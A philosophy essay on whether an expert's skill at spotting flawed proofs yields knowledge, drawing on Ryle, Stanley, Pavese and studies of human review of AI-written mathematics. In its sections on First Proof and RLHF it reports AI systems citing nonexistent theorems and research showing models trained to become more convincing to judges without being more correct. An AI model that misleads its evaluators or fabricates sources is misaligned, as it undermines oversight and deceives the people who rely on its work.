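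On this account, Ana knows how to spot flaws if she can work out, as she reads, how to test the particular proof. One proof may need a check at the endpoints, and another may need her to follow a constant through six pages to see whether it has an unstated dependence on something. Ben treats every proof alike, so he has no such ability. Ana's answers needn't be in words. Habgood-Coote mentions a climber who can work out how to climb a wall only when she has the holds in front of her, and someone who can explain a knot only by tying it and saying that this is the way. Habgood-Coote also describes Edward Craig's suggestion that knowing how is the ability to teach others, which would favour the ski instructor but might exclude Ana.

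On Habgood-Coote's account, if Ana has been working out how to test this proof, she should still be able to do something with it that Ben can't, such as return to the lemma that bothered her or choose a promising case to try. If she can only repeat that the proof is wrong, her colleague has less reason to think she was exercising this ability, even if her record shows that she has it.

### Thirty referees and thirty-nine machine-written solutions

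People have recently done Ana's job under conditions that others can inspect. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four systems on ten such problems. The systems returned thirty-nine solutions, because one system did not answer one problem for technical reasons. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were "harnesses", programs that university teams built to call public models repeatedly. Two relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro and the third on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

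Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June 2026 to referee the solutions. Two or three of them read each solution, which was identified only by an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. The editors asked them to give most weight to correctness and to choose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. In their final decisions, the editors judged five solutions essentially flawless, twelve in need of minor revisions and three in need of major revisions, and they rejected nineteen.

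Abouzaid and colleagues don't calculate a rate of agreement, but in most of their summaries the referees reached the same verdict. The disagreements they mention tend to be about how serious a fault was. One referee called a solution in computability theory essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions because some of the wording was unclear. The referees of a solution about matroids, abstract structures that generalise linear independence, found a major gap and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. They thought the missing claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. This is impressive agreement on such specialised mathematics, but the referees met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so they didn't reach their verdicts independently.

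Some of the errors were obvious once a specialist looked. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a geometry problem relied on a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the statement it was supposed to prove. The solution attributed this theorem to a paper that contains no such result. Two solutions to a probability problem relied on lemmas that the cited sources don't appear to contain, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one of these lemmas.

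Another error was much harder to spot. A problem about a heat equation with random noise asked whether the system could settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its solution as complete, but at the step it called the key point, it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. The editors remark that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, but all three referees recommended rejection.

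Ben couldn't have written these reports. Someone who constructs a counterexample, or sees that "everywhere" should be "almost everywhere", is responding to whether the argument works. The referees' reasons are therefore better evidence that they know how to spot flawed reasoning than any tally of right and wrong verdicts. But the referees' accuracy is unknown, because nobody had a separate answer key. If every referee of a solution missed the same error, the solution would appear as correct in the published results.

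We also can't tell from the editors' summaries whether any referee sensed a fault before locating it. The summaries describe faults that the referees had already found, and the four grades give a referee little way to express distrust of a proof without pointing to a gap. The closest thing to Ana's unease is one referee's doubt about a solution to a problem on Moebius bands, though even that doubt concerned a particular step. The referee found the step unclear, but on further analysis it followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks.

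### A sense of style trained on human proofs

Ana presumably formed her sense of a bad proof by reading human-written proofs. First Proof's organisers noticed that the machine-written ones read differently. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that, according to Srivastava, referees saw an unusual "texture" in some answers, with many citations for routine steps and less detail for the hardest parts. In their reports, the referees repeatedly mention hard steps that a solution skipped, sometimes with a remark that they followed by "standard arguments".

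A reviewer who reacts to this texture is in a better position than Ben, because a missing justification at the hardest step may itself be the flaw, whereas length is only a side effect of the system's difficulties. Even so, a reviewer who rejected every solution with this texture would reject some correct ones. In one topology problem, four systems had to determine whether a certain space was contractible, meaning that it can be continuously shrunk to a point. All four correctly showed that it wasn't, but their solutions explained standard facts at needless length and left out some of the less standard arguments.

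Clear writing was no more reliable as a sign of correct mathematics. One solution to the topology problem was correct, although Abouzaid and colleagues describe it as far too long, a referee judged it the least like a mathematician's work, and it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. One of the rejected solutions about matroids was easy to read, but at the most crucial step it had only a vague paragraph and some irrelevant citations. Clear writing about difficult mathematics is some evidence that a human author understands it, so a reviewer may reasonably have learned to check clear prose less carefully. With these systems, that habit could make her miss errors.

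A sound proof can also seem suspect because it is hard to read. One of the referees who found no mathematical fault in a solution to a lattice problem still thought its tangled, unmotivated arguments made it hard to check line by line. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls grading such solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". If sound machine-written proofs are often this unpleasant to read, Ana may feel uneasy about many of them. Her unease would then be weaker evidence of an error than it was when she reviewed human work. These remarks don't measure how often a mathematician's hunch about a machine-written proof is right, but they give her colleague a reason not to assume that her record with human work still applies.

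### When a label changes the verdict

People sometimes leave an error uncorrected even when it is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to reconsider a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. For about half the teachers, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

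The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers were about 1.4 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 points off if they thought an AI system had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22% of the error under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

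The teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so they only had to work out the mark and be willing to change it. The paper's title suggests instead that they failed to notice errors. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures deference to a source, not oversight under the uncertainty of real grading. The teachers surely knew how to mark five answers, so the label seems to have interfered with a skill they had. Ben is the reverse case, because he never had the skill but got good results until the system changed.

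It is less clear why the label mattered. In the researchers' analysis, teachers' opinions of the AI grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect in the harsh case. But the teachers gave these opinions after choosing their marks. The paper also reports that they rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both cases, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent. No AI system actually marked the exercises, so the results concern how teachers respond to the label, not to any particular model's reasoning.

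Experts sometimes rely too little on machines. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as statistically independent of their own information. Ana's colleague could make a similar mistake if Ana and an automatic checker both flag a proof and he counts this as two separate reasons to reject it, since both may be reacting to the same superficial feature.

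Some evidence also suggests that experts in a subject can't automatically spot a machine's errors about it. DHInsights reports experiments in which doctors judged whether a treatment worked for patients whom an AI system had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. They seemed no better at identifying the classification errors than lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers. The doctors were judging labels and recovery rates, while First Proof's referees were reading arguments in their own fields, so the result doesn't cast much doubt on the referees. It does suggest that Ana's colleague should look at her record with machine-written proofs, not just her standing as a mathematician.

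### When the systems change

Developers can also make a reviewer's habits less useful without intending to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers that people approve of. They gave people a few minutes to judge either a computer program or an answer to a question about a long text. The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

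Those models are now old, and First Proof's referees were specialists with far more time, so these percentages can't be applied to Ana. The underlying problem remains, though. Training that rewards a model whenever a judge misses an error can remove the signs judges rely on while leaving the errors in place. The clearly written matroid solution with a missing step looks like a product of this process, but the referees' comments can't show what caused it.

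More recent results show how quickly the signs can change. First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch of ten problems on 14 October. ProofCouncil, the most successful harness in June, answered nine correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. In the second batch, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each answered two fewer. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the other systems ran on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K3. Every solution from the Kimi K3 system contained major errors, so a reviewer who knows only that a proof is machine-written knows very little about how likely it is to be wrong.

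This time the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which makes it easier to see how loosely the three are related. First Proof found that the leading models cited the literature much better than before, although only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, but only one of its answers was wrong, so some of the badly written ones must have been correct. A reviewer who had learned in June to distrust clumsy prose and missing references would have raised false alarms in October.

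None of these studies tests whether a reviewer of machine-written proofs is more like Ana or Ben, but Ana's colleague could test her himself. He could change one step of a sound proof so that it no longer follows, keeping the length and tone the same. He could also have someone rewrite a flawed proof tersely without repairing it. If Ana's verdicts changed with the mathematics but not with the style, he would have good reason to say that she knows how to spot flawed reasoning, even if she never managed to explain how. If he used proofs from only one system, he would have to repeat the test when its developer released the next one.

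## Knowledge that cannot be put into words

The checklist Ana gave the novice was the best account of her method she could manage, and it left out most of what makes her good at reviewing. Some of intellectualism's critics would take this as evidence against the view. If her knowing how were knowledge of a fact, they would say, she could have told him the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds arguments of this kind in Stephen Schiffer, Michael Devitt and others. Applied to Ana, the argument runs:

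1. Anyone who knows a fact can state it.
2. Ana knows how to spot flawed reasoning, but she cannot state how she does it.
3. So her knowing how is not knowledge of a fact.

This argument is about her method. She has no trouble stating her verdict, which is that the proof is flawed.

The demand that experts explain themselves is very old. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) points out that in Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates distinguishes an art from a mere "habitude", which gets results whose cause its practitioner cannot give. By that standard, Ana would have no art, however good her record. In the modern argument, by contrast, she does know how to spot flaws, but this is not knowledge of a fact.

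### The boxer who can only demonstrate

Stanley attacks the first premise with the example of a punch-drunk boxer who is an expert at fighting southpaws, or left-handers. The boxer can't give an informative description of how he does it. But he can put up his fists, go through the movements and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." What he says is true, and he seems to know that it is.

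Stanley and Krakauer use the example to pose a dilemma. If a sentence containing "this" or "that" counts as stating a fact, the boxer can state what he knows, and so can many other people who supposedly cannot. If such sentences don't count, the first premise fails for ordinary facts. For example, someone who sees the edge of an object sticking out from behind a screen knows that this object is partly hidden, but if she has no idea what it is, she can't state that fact without saying "this".

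The dilemma works against the premise as worded, but pointing to a demonstration can leave out part of what a person knows. According to the encyclopedia, a person may act on only part of a way of doing something on any one occasion. A minute of shadow-boxing might include two jabs and a sidestep, but not what the boxer would do if his opponent changed stance. If "this" refers only to what he has just done, he hasn't yet stated the general way he fights southpaws. Ana has even less to point to, because her colleague could watch her read all afternoon and see only that she turned back from page nine to page four.

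Stanley could reply that the premise is about whether she can state the fact, not whether anyone would learn from her statement. That is fair, but it makes stating a fact very easy. Ben, who judges proofs by their length without knowing it, could flag a long proof and truthfully say "this is how I do it".

### Explaining as a separate skill

In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this kind of objection confuses knowing how to do something with knowing how to explain it. Dogs, cats and small children know how to do many things they can't explain, and the best practitioner need not be the best teacher. Explaining is a further skill that requires being good with words. An intellectualist can accept all of this and still hold that the practitioner knows a fact.

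Fodor's point explains the dog's silence better than Ana's. Ana teaches mathematics and can explain why a bound for each point need not be a bound for all of them, so a lack of verbal skill is not a very good explanation for her inability to state a supposed fact about her own work.

A better one may be that some facts are hard for anyone to state. Stanley and Krakauer quote Wittgenstein's comparison between knowing how many feet high Mont Blanc is and knowing how a clarinet sounds. We would be surprised if someone knew the height and couldn't say it, but we don't expect a clarinettist to put the sound into words. Ana can state her verdict, but her way of reading may be as hard to describe as the sound of a clarinet.

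Intellectualists can add that people use different concepts in performing a task than in describing it, so even a fluent speaker may lack words for what she thinks in a practical way. This reply again relies on practical modes of presentation, so it won't reassure anyone who found them obscure. But the argument against intellectualism works only if people can state every fact they know, and the argument's defenders haven't shown that they can.

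Stating a fact also differs from stating one's reasons for believing it. Many people know that Lincoln was president during the American Civil War but have forgotten where they learned it, an example that Stanley and Krakauer take from Alvin Goldman. Philosophers called internalists hold that a person who knows something must have access to her reasons, but Stanley and Krakauer observe that even internalists don't require her to put them into words. So Ana's inability to give her reasons doesn't by itself show that she doesn't know the proof is flawed, though it leaves open whether she does.

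### Ryle on rules that nobody has stated

In 1945, Ryle rejected the suggestion that someone like Ana knows the rules of good reasoning "implicitly", calling it a "shuffle". Its supporters said that a sharp reasoner who had never studied logic knew the logicians' formulae implicitly, and that a skilful chess player implicitly acknowledged maxims that he had never formulated and might not recognise if told them. Ryle objected that they assumed knowing how must reduce to knowing that, while admitting that nobody need ever see the player acknowledge a maxim. He added that a person could implicitly acknowledge every maxim and still play stupidly.

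But on the next page, Ryle writes that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, by stating the reasons for his actions. If somebody could state the reasons for Ana's success, an intellectualist may wonder why we shouldn't say that she knew them all along.

The two remarks are consistent, because Ryle doesn't require skilled people to state the reasons themselves. People made good arguments before Aristotle, and logicians later found what many good inferences had in common and wrote it down as a formula. Ryle calls acknowledging principles a "step-child" of applying them intelligently. He also compares criteria to spectacles, which people look through rather than at, so a reviewer who keeps consulting her rules may be having trouble using them.

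On this view, it would count against Ana's skill if nobody could ever say what she was getting right, but her own silence doesn't count against it. Her colleague can therefore look for the explanation himself, by collecting the proofs she has flagged and seeing what the faults that other people later found in them have in common. Perhaps many involve a bound that changes from one line to the next without comment. That would be a reason to distrust a proof, even if Ana had never put it that way. If he did the same for Ben, he would find that Ben flags proofs because of their length, which is no reason to think an argument fails.

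### The man who improved without remembering

Some philosophers think research on memory settles the dispute against intellectualism. In 1953 surgeons treated the severe epilepsy of a patient known as HM by removing the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not form lasting memories of new facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a five-pointed star while he could see the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before.

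Psychologists went on to distinguish declarative memory, which stores facts and events, from procedural memory, which stores skills. The argument against intellectualism uses this distinction:

1. The declarative and procedural systems are distinct.
2. The procedural system alone stores knowing how to make skilled movements.
3. The declarative system alone stores knowledge of facts.
4. So some knowing how does not require knowledge of facts.

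The third premise brings back the demand for words, since psychologists usually treat declarative knowledge as the kind that people can state.

Stanley and Krakauer reject the second premise, as does Pavese. HM received spoken instructions every time he did the task, and without them he couldn't have done it intentionally, because he wouldn't have known what the task was. Stanley and Krakauer cite a later experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could work out how to use without being told. The patients' movements improved from day to day only when someone explained the tools again each day. Someone who needed continual reminders of what a tool is would hardly count as skilled at using it.

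On this account, HM acquired only the part of the skill that Stanley and Krakauer call motor acuity, which is smoother and less variable movement. They concede that motor acuity may not be knowledge at all. They think that a skilled person has motor acuity and also knows a growing number of facts about what to do. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, reply that making skill depend on knowledge in this way treats the two as separate kinds of thing.

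The instructions show that HM needed to know some facts, but they don't explain his improvement, since he presumably heard much the same ones on the third day as on the first. Suppose Ana woke up every morning having forgotten what makes a proof flawed. Somebody could tell her in one sentence that a step fails if its premises could be true and its conclusion false. She would then find far more errors than a novice who had just heard the same sentence. She would need the sentence, but it wouldn't explain why she is better than the novice.

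The argument's supporters have therefore weakened the second premise to claim only that declarative knowledge isn't all there is to knowing how. According to the encyclopedia, Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept this. Cath replies that a person may need what the procedural system stores in order to know how to do something, even if it isn't part of that knowledge. Similarly, a person must be able to read to learn from a newspaper that a bridge has closed, but the ability to read isn't part of what he learns. Cath's position is consistent but awkward in Ana's case, because what it excludes from her knowing how may be what people admire when they say that she knows how to spot a flaw.

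Stanley had earlier given a different reply, suggesting that procedural memory might also store propositions about ways of acting. Schwartz and Drayson object that this shows only that the idea is consistent. Cognitive scientists usually posit sentence-like representations to explain inference and language, and can explain most skilled behaviour without them. This objection is serious for tennis but weaker for reviewing proofs. Ana follows inferences when she reviews a proof, so her skill is one of the most likely places to find such representations.

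### When judging is like seeing

Stanley and Krakauer don't count every trained capacity as a skill. They find it odd to say that people *know how* to tell which way a line is tilted, even though people get better at it with practice. One reason is that people typically use skills intentionally. Following Aristotle, they hold that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose, as a clown does when he trips. Someone who looks at a tilted line simply finds herself believing that it is tilted. People can even improve at detecting motion by training on displays too faint for them to notice.

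Stanley and Krakauer classify wine tasting and radiology as skills because tasters and radiologists weigh different factors before reaching an overall judgement.

Ana's work seems to include both kinds of judgement. She is like the radiologist when she decides which lemma to test and how much a failed test should count. But if a proof starts to seem wrong before she has tested anything, her belief may have come to her as the belief about the line did. Stanley and Krakauer could still count that first unease as part of her skill if her way of reading produces it, as a deliberate sip produces a taster's first impression. They could not count it if the proof's tone would have made anyone uneasy.

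### Beliefs that people would deny having

The ball players who flick their gaze ahead of the ball can describe their method, but they get it wrong, because they think that they watch the ball all the way. Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson use this case to argue against intellectualism. Knowing a fact normally requires believing it. The players know how to catch, and flicking their gaze is part of how they do it, but they don't believe that it is.

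Intellectualists can answer with an account of belief that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On this account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Suppose Athena intentionally catches the ball in game after game, always by the same method. She is disposed to do what the method requires, and doing so gets her what she wants. She therefore believes that the method is a way for her to catch the ball, whatever she says when asked, because asserting a belief is only one way of acting on it. Stalnaker concludes that intellectualists about knowing how should be *anti*-intellectualists about belief and knowledge.

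This answer seems to have the unwelcome implication that Ben believed going by length was a way for him to find flaws, although he would have been appalled at the suggestion. He was disposed to flag long proofs, and before the developer retrained the system, flagging them got him what he wanted. An intellectualist might reply that Athena catches the ball intentionally, whereas Ben never meant to go by length. But Athena doesn't mean to flick her gaze either, since she thinks she is doing the opposite. Both of them have the belief if intending the result is enough, and neither does if a person has to intend each part of the method.

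The intellectualist could accept that both have the belief and say that Ben's isn't knowledge for some other reason, perhaps because it was true only by luck. But then Ana's advantage over Ben can't just be her unspoken belief about her method, because he has one too.

### Sorting strings of letters

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have studied people who can classify things correctly without being able to say how. A. S. Reber began this research with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of letters such as VTTVTRM. People study strings that follow the rules, then judge whether new strings follow them. According to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, people do this well above chance even though they can't state the rules and have no confidence in their ability. In one experiment it quotes, subjects who said they were literally guessing classified 65% of the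 strings correctly. That figure comes from only ten people, whose scores varied widely, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

Zoltan Dienes and Ryan Scott separated two things that such a person might know. As *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars* explains, structural knowledge is knowledge of the structure of the strings she studied. Judgement knowledge is knowledge that a new string does or does not share that structure. She may be aware of both, of neither, or of the second without the first:

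| What the person is aware of | How she makes her judgement | What Ana might say in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| The structure, and that her judgement is right | By a rule or feature she can identify | "The bound on page nine depends on the point." |
| Only that her judgement is right | By intuition | "Something is wrong, but I can't say what." |
| Neither | By what feels like a guess | "If you made me choose, I would reject it." |

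Ana is in the middle row. Dienes and Scott tested whether distraction affects the two kinds of knowledge differently by having people learn a grammar while producing random numbers, a task that takes up attention. *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* summarises their finding that the extra task had no effect on how well people classified the strings, or on the measures of whether they were aware that their judgements were right. But people attributed fewer of their judgements to structure they were aware of. If reviewing works in the same way, distraction could deprive Ana of her reasons without making her verdicts less accurate.

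Besides asking people how confident they are, researchers can test what people are aware of by asking them to go against a pattern they have learned. In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, people sometimes had to choose the item that broke the pattern, but were still quite likely to choose the one that followed it. They were sensitive to the pattern but couldn't use that sensitivity to avoid it. By contrast, *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction* reports an experiment with a virtual avatar in which people attributed about half of their decisions to implicit strategies, yet could follow or avoid the pattern as instructed. Ana is more like these people, since she can set aside the proofs she distrusts when her colleague asks her to.

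The psychologists call what these people have "knowledge", but that doesn't refute the premise that anyone who knows a fact can state it, because philosophers who accept the premise can say these people are merely sensitive to a pattern. Still, the experiments make it quite credible that Ana has learned something real about proofs that she can't put into words.

They don't tell her colleague what she has learned. A string belongs with the others if it has the same structure, so a sense of what the earlier strings were like is enough for the task, even if she can't put it into words. But resembling earlier valid proofs doesn't make a proof valid. The pattern Ben picked up from experience, also without being able to state it, was length.

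It is also unclear how well such learning carries over to new material, as Ana's would need to when she moved from human proofs to machine-written ones. An earlier study by Scott and Dienes found that it carried over only when people thought they were choosing at random. *Bidirectional Transfer between Metaphorical Related Domains in Implicit Learning of Form-Meaning Connections*, which used a different task, found that it carried over best when people relied on intuition.

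### Choices that stated criteria don't predict

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared people's choices with the most predictive written criteria they could find. They gathered 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from jokes to mathematics. The mathematical judgements included which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site and which contributions the maintainers of a mathematical software library merged.

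The researchers built three kinds of predictor. One used only computer programs that check a text for some feature. Another added criteria written in words, such as "airtight steps, no hidden assumptions", and a language model scored each text against them. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the choices. The articulability gap is how much better this trained model does than the written criteria.

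They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a text that people had chosen above one they hadn't. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, so only the part of a score above 0.5 counts as signal. If the trained model scored 0.75 and the written criteria 0.70, the criteria would capture 0.20 of the available 0.25, or 80%, and the gap would be the remaining 20%. The gap ranged from 8% to 26% in the mathematical tasks and from 8% to 28% in software. It reached 39% for some tasks in peer review and creative writing.

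The researchers concluded that finding the criteria they had missed wouldn't close this gap. They estimated how much they had missed from how often a new search turned up criteria they hadn't seen before. Rewording the criteria as well as possible added at most 0.05 to the score. Two people also read texts that scored much higher with the trained model than with the criteria. They noticed clear writing, novelty and surprising turns, which they could name but often found hard to describe further.

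Like Ben, a trained model can also succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies the choices. Spangher and colleagues searched for such misleading features, including the time of day when someone posted a text, and corrected for those they found. As with Ben, they could not correct for features that nobody had found. They say they have ruled out some other explanations of the gaps but have not shown that the gaps measure tacit knowledge.

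The study also measures which answers people prefer, not which are correct. Programs meant to check the correctness of mathematical answers barely predicted which answers people accepted, scoring at most 0.55, while the written criteria scored about 0.65. The programs may have been poor at checking correctness, or people may accept answers largely for other reasons. Either way, a model that predicts which proofs mathematicians will like may also give high scores to flawed proofs that fool them.

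Even the part of the signal that the written criteria captured depends on more than their wording. "No hidden assumptions" is no more informative than the advice on Ana's checklist, and the novice who memorised that advice still missed the error. In the study, a language model had to judge whether each text met the criterion, and nobody wrote down how it did so. Spangher and colleagues therefore describe articulability as relative to the judge. A criterion that is explicit enough for Ana may be of little use to the novice, so Ana's colleague can't measure from the checklist alone how much of her skill Ana has put into words.

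## From the skill of spotting flaws to the knowledge that this argument is flawed

Suppose Ana put her whole method into words that even the novice could use. Her colleague would then know how she reads proofs, but he would still have to ask her or apply the method himself to learn whether the proof on her desk is flawed. The argument for heeding Ana leaves out this step, going directly from what she knows how to do to what she knows about one proof.

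### Why the argument fails as it stands

Intellectualists say that Ana knows a fact about her way of reading. She knows this fact even while she is asleep, and whether or not the next proof is sound, so knowing it can't be enough for her to know that a particular proof is flawed.

Someone might reply that Ana isn't asleep when her colleague asks. She has read the proof twice by her usual method, and it makes her uneasy. She could reason that there is usually a flaw when she reads this way and feels uneasy, so this proof probably has one. This is a respectable argument, but it doesn't depend on intellectualism. Its main premise is how often she is right, which her colleague can learn from her record as well as she can. She would be treating her unease like a thermometer reading. The original argument was supposed to show that she knows the proof is flawed *because* she is exercising a skill,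 so its defenders have to explain how exercising a skill can give someone knowledge.

### What "spot" and "tell" already assume

The verbs we use make it easy to miss the gap between knowing how to spot flaws and knowing that a particular argument is flawed. If Ana knows how to spot flaws and says she has spotted one, it sounds unreasonable to ask whether she knows that there is one.

Ryle called verbs such as "find", "cure", "prove" and "detect" achievement words, and "spot" belongs with them. They describe a result, whereas task verbs such as "hunt" and "treat" describe what someone does to get it. A child can hunt for a thimble that isn't in the room, but she can't find it there. However hard a mathematician has worked, he has proved a theorem only if it is true and follows from his premises. Ana's reading, checking and testing are tasks, but spotting a flaw is an achievement, so she has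 spotted one only if it was there. If the proof turns out to be sound, she must withdraw her claim to have spotted a flaw, as Ryle says he would withdraw a claim to have seen a misprint if there was no misprint.

Some philosophers concluded from this that seeing and knowing are infallible. Ryle replied that by the same reasoning some marksmen would be temporarily infallible, since nobody can hit the bull's-eye and miss it with the same shot. "She spotted a flaw, but there wasn't one" is a contradiction because "spotted" implies that the flaw was there. Ana can still think she has spotted a flaw when there isn't one.

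Ana also can't tell just by reflecting whether she has spotted anything. Ryle observes that we expect people to be able to say, without looking into it, what they have been doing, but not whether they have succeeded. He compares achievement words to a referee's vocabulary rather than a player's. Ana's colleague can accept that she has read the proof carefully and sincerely thinks she has spotted a flaw, without accepting that she has spotted one.

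Even a real achievement can be due to luck. Ryle mentions a clock that someone repairs with a random jolt and treasure that turns up at the first thrust of the spade. Being able to "tell" something requires more than a lucky success. As Longworth notes, Ryle denied that a child who announces times at random can tell the time, since the child must regularly report the time that the clock shows. So if Ana could *tell* that the proof was flawed, she didn't merely guess correctly. But her colleague would have to establish that she could tell before saying so, so he can't use the word as evidence that she knew.

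Ryle was also wary of the word "intuition". He thought people use it for work they can't coach themselves through, such as inventing jokes or judging character, and that it excuses them from answering questions about what they are doing. Calling Ana's verdict an intuition acknowledges that she gives no reasons for it, but doesn't explain why anyone should listen to her.

### Skill as a disposition to know

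In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) connect skill to particular cases more directly than their account of knowing how does. They hold that to be skilled at an activity is to be disposed to form knowledge suitable for guiding it. A skilled cook knows whether the soup is ready, and a trained detective knows whether the suspect in front of her is lying. Neither is knowledge of a way of doing something. If Ana's skill is similar, reading this proof can give her the knowledge that it is flawed.

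Stanley and Williamson cite research on cricket as part of their evidence. A ball can travel at up to 160 kilometres an hour, and advanced batsmen anticipate its path from the movement of the bowler's arm and hand before he releases it. Novices pick up less from these movements. Stanley and Williamson find it natural to describe the batsmen's skill as a disposition to know, which produces new knowledge with each ball. The knowledge has to be specific, because an archer couldn't learn from a general formula how to aim a particular bow at a particular target in that day's wind.

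The account also helps explain why, as Ryle noted, people get better at a skill gradually. According to Stanley and Williamson, a person can become more skilled by becoming disposed to know the relevant facts sooner, to know more of them, or to know better ones.

This repair moves from Ana's skill to her knowledge of the case without mentioning knowledge of a way, so it drops the premise on which philosophers have spent most of their effort. Pavese points out that if skill is a disposition to know and knowing how is a standing state, then skill alone explains what is interesting about intelligent action. Stanley and Williamson must also allow that someone can be skilled at something without knowing how to do it, which sounds wrong.

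They could avoid this by treating knowing how as a disposition too. When we say that Mary knows how to deal with children, we may mean that in most situations she comes to know how to deal with the children there. "Ana knows how to spot flaws" could likewise mean that, given a proof, she usually comes to know how she could find the flaws in it. Her knowledge would then be about that particular proof, but knowing how to look for a flaw in it is still different from knowing that it has one.

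The main difficulty for Ana's colleague is that he would have to assume what he wants to show. Her record shows that she is disposed to be *right*. Ben's record was just as good while he was responding to length, and he probably didn't know that the proofs he flagged were flawed. So if skill is a disposition to *know*, a good record isn't enough to establish it. The colleague would first have to show that Ana knew in past cases, which takes the same kind of evidence as showing that she knows now. Stanley and Williamson aren't reasoning in a circle, because they are explaining what skill is, not arguing that a particular reviewer has it.

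Whether he can avoid this problem depends partly on whether skill or knowledge comes first. In *Skill in Epistemology I*, Pavese describes Imogen Dickie's argument that skill comes first. When Robin Hood intends to hit a target, his intention reliably leads him to do what is needed to hit it. He may also know how to shoot under the conditions, but Dickie thinks this knowledge may result from his skill rather than guide it. People acquire skills through talent, mindless repetition, imitation and even hypnosis, so ordinary evidence that would justify what a skilled person knows is often hard to find. Dickie proposes that the skill itself justifies it.

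If Dickie is right, the colleague could establish Ana's skill by testing her and then use the skill to explain why she knows. Stanley and Williamson reject this order of explanation because they think a skill's relation to knowledge makes it the skill it is. Pavese suggests that more basic capacities, which aren't themselves skills, could provide the justification. Ana's capacity to keep several conditions in mind at once might be an example. The colleague could test for this capacity without first deciding whether she knew anything about past proofs.

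Other cases suggest that a person can have either skill or the disposition to know without the other. Pavese imagines someone who knows the answers to mathematical problems because he always consults a reliable app on his phone. He is disposed to know the answers but isn't skilled at finding them. Likewise, a reviewer who ran every proof through a dependable checking program could know which ones were flawed without being any good at spotting flaws. Conversely, Riley (2017) argues in *What skill is not* that a skilled person may be disposed against using her skill and against forming the knowledge that goes with it. If Ana retired and refused to look at another proof, she wouldn't immediately lose her skill.

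Even if Ana has a disposition to know, this verdict may not come from it. Just as a fragile glass in hard packing won't break when struck, Ana may fail to exercise her skill when she is tired. It is also unclear which fact her skill would lead her to know. To guide her reading, she might only need to know that a step deserves a second look, which can be true of a sound step. Her unease could then come from real skill and knowledge even if the proof is correct.

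### Success through competence

Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge in terms of skill or competence. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. An unskilled archer may hit the target because a gust of wind carries her arrow there. A skilled archer may also hit it by luck, if one gust blows her well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" only if it succeeds *because of* the archer's skill. He holds that knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. John Greco similarly argues that knowledge is success that comes from ability.

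On this account, Ana knows that the proof is flawed if three things are true:

1. She believes that the proof is flawed.
2. The proof is flawed.
3. She is right because of her competence at telling flawed proofs from sound ones.

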